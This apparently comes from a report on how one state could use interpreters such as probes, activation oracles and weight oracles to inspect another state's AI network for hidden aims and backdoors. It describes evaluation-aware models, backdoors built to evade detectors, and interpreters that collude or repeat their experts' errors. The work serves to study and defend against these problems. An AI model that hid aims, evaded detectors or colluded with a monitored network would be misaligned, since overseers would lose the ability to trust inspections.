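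The hardest model answered maths questions incorrectly in English but correctly in Spanish. When the conversation included an example of this behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to customers marked as businesses. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to those customers, but only 2 percent of the same denials when the prompt marked the customer as a free user, probably because the model had no such goal in that setting. State A could therefore miss a goal by asking about it in the wrong context.

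State A also has to think of the goal to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues always asked about a specific goal, so their results don't show how well the method would work if State A could only ask whether the network was hiding anything.

A single well-defined question can also be hard to answer. State A wants to know whether State B's network recognises that it is under inspection, because the network might behave well only when it does. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put a symbol in its answer when it recognised a test, without saying so in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best version of an activation oracle had a median AUROC of 0.63 over four sets of prompts, compared with 0.66 for the best probe and 0.72 for a method that translates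 activations into likely words. On one of the four sets, none of these did measurably better than chance. The symbol is only a proxy for what the model recognised, but answers this unreliable would be nearly useless to State A.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

An interpreter that reads weights doesn't need State A to find the right context. It can also look for signs of tampering rather than for a particular aim. Kabra and colleagues trained their weight oracle on toy networks that had no backdoors, only harmless peculiarities such as dead neurons or unusually large weights. The oracle learned to answer 17 fixed questions, including whether one pathway through the network was strong enough to override the network's normal behaviour.

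They then tested it on 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one score. On one type of backdoor, the score had an AUROC of 0.93. It caught 94 percent of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, a flagged network would have only about a 4.5 percent chance of being backdoored.

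On a mixture of four types, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The table breaks this result down and adds two more specialised tools: a formula that measures the statistical traces a standard backdoor tends to leave, and a weight oracle that had first learned to simulate how the toy networks compute their outputs.

| Type of backdoor | Statistical formula | Weight oracle | Weight oracle trained first on simulation |
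|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Trained to avoid known detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Routed through another part of the network | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Very faint | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Both specialised tools beat the ordinary weight oracle on the standard backdoor, but were close to chance on the last two backdoor types. State B would choose one of those two types if it knew which tool State A was using. The ordinary oracle never scored below 0.74. Its fixed list of questions worked on backdoors it had never seen because the questions were about symptoms, which different backdoors can share. These were toy networks, so the results may not hold for large ones.

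General-purpose models can find some tampering in larger networks without special training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days testing whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read weights as plain text, without running code. In one test, they gave it two language models with 190 million parameters each and told it that one had been poisoned. Astra picked the right one in all ten runs when the poisoning happened throughout training, and in seven of ten when it happened at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right about 17 percent of the time, so the second result is weak evidence.

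They also tested adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra picked the malicious adapter over a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than guessing when the malicious adapter had a backdoor, picking correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

Astra never identified a trigger or described what the tampering did. It mostly concluded that the model poisoned at the end of training had learned to stop writing early, but the trigger actually made that model write gibberish. State A would have an even harder task, because it would have no clean copy for comparison and would not be told that one of two networks had been tampered with.

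An interpreter can also miss something unfamiliar when it is asked an open question. Goworek and colleagues designed games, trained small networks to play them, and asked Astra what each network did. In one game, the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly and noticed that the player had to avoid moving hazards, but missed that the ship was firing them. In all three runs, it called the game Frogger, an old arcade game about crossing a busy road. The layout may really have resembled Frogger's, but a broad interpreter might likewise describe a strange aim as the nearest familiar one. In that sense it too chooses from a list, made up of what it met in training.

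### Eliciting latent knowledge

An interpreter may have the information State A needs and still not report it. Bersia and Gaintseva saw this in their specialised oracles, which held the secret word internally even when they failed to say it. They relate their work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and Mark Xu set out in 2021. This problem is hard to solve when the people who grade a system's answers know less than the system.

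Suppose State A trains an interpreter on 1,000 networks and has its experts decide which answers are correct. The interpreter could learn to report what each network represents, or to predict what the experts would believe about it. Both methods give the same answer and score equally whenever the experts are right. But if the experts misjudge 30 networks, the first method scores 970 points and the second scores 1,000, so training favours an interpreter that repeats the experts' mistakes.

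When this interpreter reads a network that would fool State A's experts, it answers "no", even if its own activations contain the evidence. It can fail this way without having goals, so removing goals doesn't solve the problem. LawZero plans to label data as "someone claimed x" partly to avoid this, because the experts' verdicts would then enter training as claims rather than facts.

State A can also train the interpreter on networks whose aims it planted, since it then knows the right answers without asking experts to judge. This is a good argument for narrow questions. But the interpreter might learn to recognise only the kinds of aim that State A's engineers plant, and do as well in training as one that had learned to detect aims in general. The two would differ only on aims the engineers hadn't thought of, and the engineers have no correct answers to check against for those.

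Some open questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about something in the second, which supplied the correct answer. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Replacing an older set of questions with these raised the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, the largest single improvement they found. But a network may never write down a hidden aim, and then this training would not reward the oracle for finding it.

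### The breadth of questions and the length of goals

People might call an interpreter narrow because it answers few questions or because it has no goals beyond its present task, but neither property implies the other. An interpreter that may only say "yes" or "no" could still have a ten-year plan that requires just one false "no". LawZero's Predictor would answer questions on any subject and have no goals. The argument against collusion depends on how much weight the interpreter gives to later benefits, not on how many questions it can answer.

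Limiting the questions still helps State A indirectly, because its tests can cover a larger share of what the interpreter will have to do. A small probe may also be enough for the task, and a probe is too simple to plan anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that activation oracles may lack probes' immunity to collusion because the oracles share so much machinery with the base model.

State A could try to get both advantages by using a broad interpreter without memory. State A would start a fresh copy for each question and delete it afterwards, which would prevent bargains and plans that take several sessions. But every copy has the same weights. If those weights contain a preference for protecting State B's network, every copy has that preference, and asking more questions won't help.

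Deleting the interpreter's memory could also make some aims harder to find. One answer might show that State B's network keeps track of State A's elections, and another that it models how rumours spread. Neither is alarming by itself, and no copy of the interpreter sees both. People or ordinary code would have to put the answers together.

A broad interpreter without memory would therefore be as safe from collusion as a narrow one if its weights contained no long-term goals. But State A would have less reason to believe that they contained none, because it would probably have to start from a capable language model and could test only a tiny fraction of the questions the interpreter can answer.

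### One broad interpreter or many narrow ones

State A could instead build 50 narrow detectors, each for a different aim. It could test each one thoroughly, and a fault in one would leave the other 49 working. If each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, a harmless network would set off at least one of them about 39 percent of the time. State A would have the resources to investigate that many alarms.

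But State B can still choose an aim that none of the 50 detectors covers. Kabra and colleagues' results suggest that combining narrow tools may not close the gap. They tested a second statistical detector, which measured the overall size of the weights. On very faint backdoors it scored 0.60, better than the formula in the table but well below the weight oracle's 0.77.

A broad interpreter could suggest what else the narrow ones should look for. Suppose State A asks its 1,000 open questions and gets ten false alarms and one real one. Its engineers could turn each alarm into a hypothesis about a specific aim, give test networks that aim, and train a detector for it. If the new detectors catch 95 percent of real aims and have a 1 percent false-alarm rate, they would clear nearly all the false alarms. This works only if the detectors don't repeat the broad interpreter's mistakes, which they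 might if they read the same activations. Tests of the network's behaviour would be a more independent check.

If the open questions raise a real alarm for 40 percent of the aims that the fixed list misses, and the follow-up confirms 95 percent of those alarms, State A finds 38 percent of those missed aims. Its overall detection rate rises from 76 to about 85 percent. Against a host that knows the list and has picked an aim outside it, the rate rises from zero to 38 percent. But State A then has to investigate about ten false alarms in every inspection.

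This arrangement also limits the damage a colluding broad interpreter could do. It could keep quiet about State B's aim, but State A would still have the results from its narrow detectors. State A would be no worse off than if it had used those detectors alone, as long as it never treats the broad interpreter's silence as a reason to trust the network.
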